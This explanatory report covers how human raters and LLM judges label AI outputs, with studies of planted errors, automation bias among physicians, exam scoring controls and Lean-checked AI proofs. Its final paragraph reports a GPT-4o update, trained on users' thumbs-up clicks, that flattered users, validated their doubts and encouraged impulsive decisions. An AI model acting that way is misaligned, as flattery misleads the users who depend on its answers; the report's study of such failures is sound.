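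Training raters for extension closely resembles training them to score essays, with the designers' judgments as the target scores. But InstructGPT's instructions did not make this role clear. Coyne points out that labelers told to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could have followed company policy, their own views, or what they thought most people believed.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classifies this as evidence, because the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". His examples of authority include jury learning, in which a developer decides which groups should determine a system's verdicts, and in what proportions.

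A developer can't use the same panel both to extend its own researchers' judgment and to represent the public's. If it removes people who disagree with its researchers, the remaining panel no longer represents the public. Coyne also warns that a company could present decisions as the public's while keeping control of them, and so appear less responsible for any harm.

### One question about a vaccine

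Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether the measles vaccine is safe for a two-year-old and whether schools should be allowed to require it. Two answers give the same medical facts, including which children should not have the vaccine. Answer A then argues that schools should require it, while answer B gives the arguments on both sides and takes no position.

#### Labelers as an extension of the designers

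If the developer's policy is to explain medical facts and stay neutral on political questions, training should teach labelers that policy with sample answers and feedback on borderline cases. They should learn, for example, that "the vaccine is safe" is a medical claim, so the chatbot need not be neutral about it.

B is the correct choice under this policy, so a labeler who picks A has made an error, whatever the merits of school requirements. The developer can combine labels by majority vote, which should remove occasional slips. If most labelers choose A, the developer can overrule them and improve the training.

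#### Labelers as evidence

Labelers can provide evidence about the medical part of the answers. The developer should choose people with relevant knowledge and train them to check each claim against good medical sources. If they disagree about whether a particular child can safely have the vaccine, at least one of them is wrong or the medical evidence is unclear.

A majority vote works well if labelers are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each labeler's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, and adding more labelers makes the result worse.

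If the developer instead wants to know whether parents would find an answer condescending, it should ask a representative sample of parents and teach them only how to use the form. Disagreement is part of the information, so the developer should record the percentages. If 30% find the answer condescending, a majority label of "not condescending" would hide that.

Neither kind of evidence settles whether the chatbot should take a side on school requirements. Medical research can inform that debate, but people who accept the same facts may still disagree about parents' rights and public health.

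#### Labelers as an authority

Coyne recommends giving labelers authority over how a chatbot handles political controversies. The developer would choose a random or representative group of labelers and ask them whether the chatbot should take a position on school requirements. Training should explain the medical facts, the arguments and how the developer will use the decision. It should not include target scores for the political question, because labelers who learn to reproduce the developer's answer can't give the developer independent direction.

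Disagreement here isn't error, and high agreement doesn't show that the training was good. The group needs a fair rule for making decisions, and the developer should announce that rule beforehand. Majority vote is the usual choice, but the same minority may lose every time, so the developer might give some groups extra weight or protection.

Training the model can undo the rule. Suppose 58% of the group prefer B and 42% prefer A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32. If the model originally gives each answer half the time, the training formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that it will give B 83% of the time at $\beta = 5$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$, where a higher $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Strong optimization alone would therefore keep a developer from getting a chatbot whose answers reflect the 58–42 split, because the chatbot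 would give B far more often.

### One trained standard or several

The first argument for training labelers to a single standard is that it makes the chatbot more predictable. If labelers follow one policy, the developer can tell users how the chatbot should handle a question about vaccines, test whether it does so and correct it when it doesn't. A reward model trained on labels that follow conflicting policies may learn a compromise that nobody chose.

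A single standard also makes clear who is accountable. Coyne argues that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, whereas the other two roles give the developer grounds to say that experts or the public made the decision. He adds that companies have a legitimate interest in their products' tone, so they can reasonably make it formal or cheerful without consulting anyone.

However, a single official standard would let a small group of designers decide contested questions for people who never agreed to accept their judgment. Labelers who disagreed would have to adopt the official view or leave, so the data would show little sign of their objections. Better training would also spread any bias in the designers' standard.

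A stated use helps ACT more than it can help a chatbot developer, because ACT can define good writing for one kind of essay. InstructGPT's labelers judged stories, summaries, brainstorming, factual answers and casual conversation, and no single definition of "helpful" will suit all of those tasks.

Letting each user set the standard would avoid imposing one view, and it may work well for preferences about length or format. But some users have no stable preference to learn, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn. A chatbot that adapts to each user's beliefs may also tell a parent who fears vaccines that the fear is justified.

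Coyne recommends giving labelers a different role for each quality the developer wants to judge. For the vaccine question, trained experts could check the medical claims, the developer could set the tone, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot takes a political position. This seems better than one standard for everything, though it costs more. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting judgments, and Coyne notes that this raises the same question of whether designers, evidence or the public should settle it.

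## Studies of experts judging work they could not have produced

Asking experts to check a chatbot's medical claims works only if they can tell which claims are true. Anyone who trains raters to check such claims must also be able to tell, because a trainer who sets the wrong target score teaches raters the wrong answer.

Suppose labelers choose between two answers to hard technical questions, and the trainer's own choice is right 70% of the time. A labeler who is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the trainer's, will match the trainer on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs. The trainer will correct the labeler on the other 38%, and the labeler will have been right in 24 of every 38 corrections. If the labeler learns to match the trainer perfectly, the training records will show an improvement from 62% to 100%, while the labeler's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

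### Unfamiliar, too long or beyond any expert

Some content is unfamiliar to one rater but not to others. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 videos on science, mathematics and computing. The narrator of one video said that DNA replicates in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. It actually replicates before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. More practice with the rating scale wouldn't have helped. The remedy is to find a better-qualified rater, since a biologist could have set the right target score.

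Other raters know enough but have too little time, like the evaluators who had three minutes to judge answers about a long passage. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs, $L$ is the time a proper review of each one takes, and $C$ is the reviewers' total time. If 1,000 reports need five hours each and the team has 2,000 hours, it can review 400 of them properly or give each one two hours. Naito cites research on what patent examiners do in this position. When promotion left them with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

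A trainer can set target scores for long outputs by giving experts as much time as they need to score a few samples. But raters who learn from those samples will have less time per output in live work, and training can't make up for the lack of time.

No available expert can set a target score for the hardest work by reading it, however long they spend. The score has to come from another source, such as a computer check or later events.

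### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test how well people check difficult work by adding errors to it. The researchers then know which items are wrong, even if the people checking can't tell.

In a study by Dong and colleagues, each expert first scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, without help. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had deliberately made 26 of the AI's scores wrong by moving them at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not about the changes.

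The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the score 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave the same low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught bigger errors more often. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four, which put the score at the wrong end of the scale.

Dong and colleagues excluded errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so results would probably have been worse for content beyond the experts' knowledge. They also excluded cases where the experts had no clear consensus. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, which is a weak way to set them. However, the experts separated planted errors from correct scores about equally well under four other ways of setting the reference scores.

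The experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them where the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This caution limited the effect of the planted errors, and only 17% of the revisions the experts made in response to those errors moved towards the false score.

#### Doctors with faulty advice

Physicians in a 2025 trial in Pakistan were less cautious. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

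These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If it came entirely from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on each. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it clearly did not protect them enough from the errors.

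Long experience in the subject seems to help more, but it isn't enough either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A test using only correct suggestions would therefore have missed most of the difference between the two groups.

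Many of these radiologists deferred even though they could read mammograms themselves. People probably defer more when they can't check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people rely more on an AI's output as it becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

Experts can also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Some physicians with access may not have consulted the model much, but the gain should have been larger if they could have recognised its better answers.

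Human review works much better when the reviewer has something to compare the output with. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can check such a note against the recording or their memory of the appointment. Omissions were still hard to spot, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

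Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested an LLM judge on pairs of clinical notes with and without false statements. The judge scored 0.94 on constructed errors but 0.83 on errors that physicians had curated. The study did not test people, but if human reviewers also find constructed errors easier to catch, the catch rates in planted-error experiments are too high.

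### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Errors were common in all of these experiments. Half of the recommendations given to the Pakistani physicians who received faulty advice were wrong, and about a quarter of the AI scores in Dong's analysis of planted errors were false. Errors become rarer as models improve. Naito writes, based on earlier automation research, that reviewers then check less and miss a disproportionate share of the remaining errors.

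Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a share $p$ of outputs is wrong, and a reviewer flags a share $d$ of wrong outputs and a share $f$ of correct ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Dong's experts flagged 44% of wrong outputs ($d = 0.44$) and 10% of correct ones ($f = 0.10$). If a quarter of outputs were wrong, 59% of the flags raised by a reviewer with these rates would be correct. If 1% were wrong, only 4% of the flags would be correct, and the reviewer would raise about 23 flags for every error caught.

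A reviewer who is nearly always wrong to object will probably start to demand stronger evidence before objecting. If the reviewer's impressions of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves with equal spread, demanding enough evidence to cut false alarms to 1% has the following effect:

| False alarms | Errors caught | Flags that are right when 25% of outputs are wrong | Flags that are right when 1% are wrong |
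|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 59% | 4% |
| 1% | 12% | 79% | 10% |

The reviewer is equally able to tell good outputs from bad in both rows, but misses far more errors in the second. Training that warns reviewers to be suspicious would move them back towards the first row, where they catch more errors but raise more false alarms. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, a reviewer has to get better at telling good outputs from bad.

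Naito adds that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect. If 100,000 answers contain 1,000 errors and reviewers catch 12% of them, the developer sees 120 errors and may conclude that the model is wrong about once in 800 answers. Planting known errors among the outputs would reveal the low catch rate and, by making errors more common, should give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

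### A proof of 17 million lines

A developer can plant errors only in work that someone already understands. In research mathematics, such work can come from problems that experts have solved but not published. Anthropic (2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten such problems from mathematicians at Stanford, Harvard and other universities. Graders can compare a proof with the known solution, but they still have to read any proof that uses a different approach.

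The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no known solution when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, on November 20, 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, just a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The code ran to about 17 million lines, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

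The next day, the Lean community certified the proof as correct. Lean, which dates from 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community checked four things:

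1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly that statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

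Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a further check, by an independently written kernel, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. He also confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions added.

The first item still requires human judgment. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem people care about. This was easy to judge here because the statement is short and already existed. More than a year before the proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on the work that produced the statement, so the experts didn't have to rely on a version written by the people claiming to have proved it.

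With Lean, experts who couldn't have checked 17 million lines of code had to judge only a short statement and the definitions behind it. Rater training can add little to the part the computer checked. Agreement between mathematicians who had skimmed the code would have been far weaker evidence than the kernel's check.

### Clarity, importance and credit

A correct proof can still be incomprehensible. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann proof was right before they could explain it in ordinary mathematical terms. Rubinstein began writing a human-readable account of it with help from AI systems. By November 22 the draft was 265 pages long, but it did not prove the main inequality. It reduced the inequality to thirteen hypotheses that still needed proof.

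STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, now requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work, to show that the authors understand it. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A conference may reasonably want both a clear explanation, as evidence that the author understands a theorem, and a Lean proof, as evidence that the theorem is true, since neither can replace the other.

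Importance also needs a human judge. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is Yuen's response to an AI proof that settled a problem open since Yuen's partial solution in 2016. Yuen presumes the proof is correct and notes that there is supposedly a Lean version. The problem was one of Yuen's favourites, but Yuen doesn't rank it anywhere near the most important in quantum information theory. A specialist's opinion matters here, but another specialist could rank the problem higher without either being wrong.

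Deciding who deserves credit requires knowing the field's history. In November 2026, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

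OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, led to a sharper dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that rumours of a method he was developing with Alpöge had reached OpenAI before the pair could publish, Scientific American reported. The magazine also reported that the approach the AI used came originally from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Lean can't help settle this dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it.

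Trainers could use sample proofs with target scores to teach people to rate clarity, much as they teach essay readers. Importance is closer to the contested constructs, because a trainer would first have to choose whose view of the field to teach.

### Fields where the answer comes later

Lean works because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly. A doctor can't state "this patient has cancer" in a form a computer could prove, but a biopsy may show whether it's true. A trainer can collect old scans with known outcomes and use those outcomes as target scores. Radiologists who practise on these scans get feedback that doesn't depend on another radiologist's opinion, so it can expose a shared bias that experts would build into any target they set themselves.

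But doctors order biopsies mainly when they suspect something, so cancers that everyone missed may be absent from the collection. In other fields, institutions learn the outcome only in cases they acted on. A bank can see whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have.

Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck. If one kind of advice works 70% of the time and another 60%, a researcher would need about 350 outcomes for each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single outcome is therefore a poor target score for one piece of advice, although hundreds of outcomes can show which kind to prefer.

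If an AI model writes a business plan whose results take two years to appear, its developer will probably have replaced the model by then. The outcomes could still help train raters to recognize good advice, as long as newer models don't fail in different ways.

### Business advice without an answer key

For much professional work, a computer can't check the answer and outcomes don't establish whether it was right. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of work with 47 business professionals, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they knew first-hand. In each case, the professionals could have seen what resulted from the company's decision, but not what would have resulted from following a model's advice.

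The authors used their own experience in place of an answer key. For each question, they wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain. Two evaluators from the same field then judged answers from six models, using the checklist, a five-part rubric and an overall ranking. Each evaluator spent about five hours per question, and the total came to more than 4,000 hours.

Even with that much time, the evaluators often disagreed. The correlation between two evaluators' scores was 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist. Their overall rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, they put two answers in the same order about 67% of the time, somewhat less often than InstructGPT's labelers did.

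By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two evaluators' scores would raise reliability to about 0.45 for the rubric and 0.68 for the checklist. A checklist is easier to apply consistently because it requires narrower judgments, such as whether a plan includes a meeting with the works council. But consistent scores don't show that the list has the right items. Each list had a single author, and an answer would get no credit for a better idea that the author hadn't considered.

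Averages over many questions were much more dependable than single judgments. The ten strictest evaluators and the ten most lenient ranked the models in nearly the same order. A developer could therefore use such evaluators to choose between models, but would have good reason to distrust any single label.

Arnal and colleagues also compared the models with experts, whose answers to 33 of the questions passed 92.4% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, passed on 56.9% of the full set. The comparison favours the experts, because the people who wrote those answers had also written the checklists. Question authors had also rewritten their questions, taking about 30 attempts on average, until a smaller model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist. The evaluators didn't know which answers were human, but that can't correct for either advantage.

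### AI critiques as an aid

A rater who can't find the errors in an output could ask another model to look for them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which human reviewers also find hard to spot. Litvak did not count false positives, so a rater using these systems might have to sort through many of them to find the real errors.

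Models and people can find different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer researchers had presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those and three others that the evaluator had missed. In Dong's study, the AI judge caught the mistake about DNA replication that all 12 experts had accepted.

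Some experimental evidence suggests that warnings from other models help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

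Dong's experts also came closer to the reference scores after seeing the AI's unaltered comments, with their average error falling from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The error fell less, by 0.05 to 0.10 points, when the references were based only on the experts' own ratings. No group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. A developer could likewise have labelers record a choice before they see a critique and another afterward. Comparing the two choices on pairs with known answers would show whether the critiques correct more mistakes than they cause.

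## Operating records from mass scoring and deployed AI systems

Testing programs collect enormous numbers of human judgments, and their published records show how much checking they still do at that scale. These records are relevant to AI developers, who need so many labels that the slow, careful methods used to train and check essay readers might be impractical.

### How many judgments people make

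The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, includes questions that students answer in their own words. NCES, the statistics agency that runs it, publishes the number of these answers that people scored. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which can earn American high-school students college credit, are larger, according to College Board's *2025 AP Exams* (2025). Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, publishes totals for the main school-leaving qualifications.

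| Program | Work scored by people | Raters | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP maths, 2022 | 2,062,555 answers | 128 | 16,100 |
| NAEP reading, 2022 | 1,495,327 answers | 231 | 6,500 |
| AP exams, 2025 | more than 20 million answers | more than 31,000 | about 650 |
| GCSE, AS and A level, England, summer 2025 | more than 17 million scripts | about 73,000 contracts | about 230 per contract |

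Published collections of human preference labels are much smaller. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of AI answers for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained reward models on 26 million of them, but people fully checked fewer than 500,000. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total nearer 100,000. Anthropic's public dataset, which Wu used to test reversed labels, supplied 160,800 pairs for training. Companies may hold far larger private collections, but on the published figures, AP readers make at least 40 times as many judgments in a few weeks as Liu's annotators made in nine months.

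More labels don't necessarily produce a better reward model. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data and saw almost no improvement. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, many of them labeled by language models, beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

The number of human judgments is therefore a weak reason to think rater training can't transfer to AI labeling. Other features of AI labeling make the usual checks harder to run.

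### How testing agencies check mass scoring

AP readers must score 18 sample essays to qualify. The Glen Echo's *Inside AP Scoring* (2026) reports that those who don't meet the official standard within three attempts are removed. NAEP scorers need a university degree and train on one question at a time. For longer answers, they must also score a set of responses that experts have already scored.

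English exam boards hide answers with known scores, called "seeds", in the marking queue. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, official guidance from June 2026, senior examiners choose the seeds and agree on their marks before marking starts.

Agencies also have a second person score some of the answers. On NAEP's large assessments, a second scorer sees about 1,000 of every 20,000 answers to a question, or 5%. On smaller ones, a second scorer sees about 500 of every 2,000, or 25%. Larger assessments can check a smaller share, at a lower cost per answer, because the precision of the check depends mainly on how many answers are scored twice. If two scorers agree on 90% of 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 2 points, whether the full set contains 20,000 answers or 2 million.

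Supervisors reread about 5% of each NAEP scorer's work. To detect drift, current scorers rescore answers from an earlier year, and NCES compares the new scores with the old ones.

When these checks reveal a bad scorer, an agency has to decide what to do with the scores already given. Palermo, who works for a scoring contractor, writes in *The Quest for Consistency* that American state programs typically double-score 10–20% of answers. Palermo objects to correcting only the disagreements found in that sample, because students outside it don't get the same chance of a correction. The paper recommends using hidden answers to find inaccurate raters, then rescoring their work.

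Second labels are easier to allocate in preference annotation because no student is owed equal treatment. A developer can collect them where they help most, such as on close pairs, where Wu found that wrong labels changed the reward model's preferences most.

### Thinly spread workers and examples that go stale

OpenAI usually collected only one label per pair for InstructGPT. A developer that does this could measure disagreement by double-labeling a sample, as NAEP does. Identifying inaccurate labelers is harder because it takes many checks on each person.

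Suppose a developer wants labelers who are right at least 80% of the time, and one labeler is right only 60% of the time. The developer needs about 35 hidden check pairs to have an 80% chance of catching that labeler while keeping the risk of failing someone who just meets the standard below 5%. If one pair in 20 is a hidden check, a labeler has to label 700 pairs to see 35 checks. An average NAEP maths scorer reaches that volume very early, but someone who labels 50 pairs through a website and leaves will have seen only two or three checks.

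Raters who leave too soon for training and checking to be worthwhile are a bigger problem than raters who work remotely. College Board holds its scoring sessions partly online, and Raczynski's readers trained about as well alone as in a group.

Hidden examples also go out of date. NAEP can reuse an old answer because this year's students make much the same mistakes on the same question. AI models change faster. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and each can remove familiar mistakes and introduce new ones. A labeler may pass every hidden check while missing the current model's errors, much as the automated judge for freelance projects accepted too much work from newer models. Old outputs may also look dated enough for labelers to recognise them as tests.

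Old pairs are still useful for measuring drift. If labelers do worse on pairs they used to judge correctly, their standards or effort have probably changed. If they still do well on the old pairs but badly on new pairs with known answers, the new outputs are harder to judge. A developer needs both sets to tell these problems apart.

### A worked example of the cost

Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 pairs and hires 50 labelers at $30 an hour. Best of SNO's *A behind-the-scenes peek into AP Reading* gives that rate for AP readers, who are also paid for training. If each label takes two minutes, it costs $1. The other figures below are also assumptions.

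| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 100,000 pairs | $100,000 |
| Training | 8 hours for each of 50 labelers | $12,000 |
| Second labels | 10% of pairs | $10,000 |
| Known answers for hidden pairs | 500 pairs, three experts each, 10 minutes at $90 an hour | $22,500 |
| Labeling the hidden pairs | 100 for each labeler | $5,000 |
| Total | | $149,500 |

Training and checking add about 50% to the cost. If 2,000 people labeled 50 pairs each, giving them all the same training would cost $480,000 instead of $12,000, and the total would rise to $617,500 for the same number of pairs. With the same 5,000 hidden labels, each person would be checked only two or three times.

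Preparing fresh hidden pairs for a new model version costs another $22,500. A large company can afford that, but the cost would be much higher for work that takes experts hours to judge, like the business questions in *EuroExec*.

Liu and colleagues report a much lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, with each label taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At $0.50 each, 100,000 labels would cost $50,000, and the controls would look expensive by comparison. A developer choosing on price would be tempted to drop the controls or have software do the labeling.

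### Letting software do most of the scoring

Texas redesigned its school tests to include more written answers, and the state estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15–20 million a year, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, after it introduced automated scoring.

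The Texas Education Agency says that software scores every answer first and at least 25% then go to human scorers, whose scores the agency uses to monitor the software. Its study of the spring 2024 tests found that the software performed badly on answers it had marked as low-confidence, which supports sending those answers to people. When Dallas schools asked for thousands of tests to be rescored, about a third of the scores went up. A district has good reason to pick tests it thinks were scored too low, so that share isn't a general error rate.

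#### How Skywork combined people and models

Liu and colleagues also used a small amount of human work to guide a large amount of automated work:

1. Language models described each pair of answers. They noted the type of task, how contested the choice was and what a good answer should contain.
2. Annotators corrected these descriptions and chose the better answer. They could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.
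3. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models, tested it against the gold labels, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong.
4. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold-labeled pairs as examples.

After eight rounds, reward models and LLM judges sorted tens of millions more pairs without any further human labels.

To test the method, the researchers labeled the gold pairs again in several ways and measured agreement with the gold labels:

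| Who labeled the pairs again | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The table shows which method best reproduces the gold labels, but not whether those labels are right, so it can't establish that people and models together are more accurate than people alone. The people who made the gold labels had used language models and followed guidelines that language models had drafted. For many objective questions, they also saw a model's verdict before choosing. Labels made with similar help will tend to match the gold labels, including any mistakes that came from the models. The last method had a further advantage because it used other gold labels as examples.

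Tests whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems and programs, provide better evidence. On one set of such tests, the main 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 83.4%, compared with 64.4% for the best earlier model of the same kind, so its training labels must have contained information about correctness.

Another experiment is closer to rater training. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had the descriptions and guidelines, and by 3.2 when they had the full procedure and tools. The 0.4-point gain is too small to mean much, since the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points. If the annotators used the full procedure last,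 practice may explain part of the largest gain. Even so, giving people a way to check answers seems to have helped much more than giving them guidelines alone.

The method provides little evidence about contested qualities, because annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not represent minority preferences.

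### LLM judges with human raters' faults

Some developers use an LLM judge instead of people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested such judges with the methods psychologists use on essay readers. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays by American students. Including extra checks, the study took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460, or less than half a cent per call.

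#### Severity

On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlation wouldn't have noticed the 219-point difference between these two.

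The judges also differed from one another much more than people did. On the American essays, the average scores of two trained readers differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Part of that difference arises from comparing eleven judges with only two people, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much after Sunkavalli corrected for this.

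Severity matters most when a score decides whether work passes. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. After Sunkavalli adjusted the judge's scores using 100 human-scored essays, wrongful fails dropped to 10% of essays, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed.

When the same judge scored an essay repeatedly, the average score became steadier but no more accurate, as one would expect if the error is a bias.

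#### Halo

Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained readers. But it compared the judges on Brazilian essays with the readers on American ones, and a later check on the same American essays suggested the opposite. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

In a small test of six judges, asking for each criterion's score in a separate call roughly halved the halo measure. Human raters could try a similar approach by scoring a batch of answers on one criterion before starting the next criterion.

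#### Changes between versions

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models from the same companies. A negative shift means that the newer model was more severe.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | –133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | –19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
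| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | –71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 to score essays halfway through a year, its students would appear to have become much worse at writing. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts in scoring, while the smallest would take about 100 essays. One model became unavailable during the study, so a developer can't assume that an old judge will still be available for comparison.

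Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with people, yet in four of the five cases a version of kappa, which measures agreement, also changed. But kappa falls when one rater becomes more severe, whereas correlation doesn't, and the correlations hardly moved. An update may therefore matter much less to a developer who uses a judge only to choose the better of two answers than to one who compares its scores with a pass mark, though Sunkavalli did not test paired choices.

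These figures may not be typical of all LLM judges. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. The judges in Sunkavalli's study had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer, which left no room to explain their reasoning before giving a score. Newer models may also do better. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from practice websites that did not record who had marked them, so some of the disagreement may be due to human scoring errors.

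### OpenAI's users and expert testers

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They are untrained raters judging answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias towards agreement in this situation.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update trained with these clicks as an additional reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

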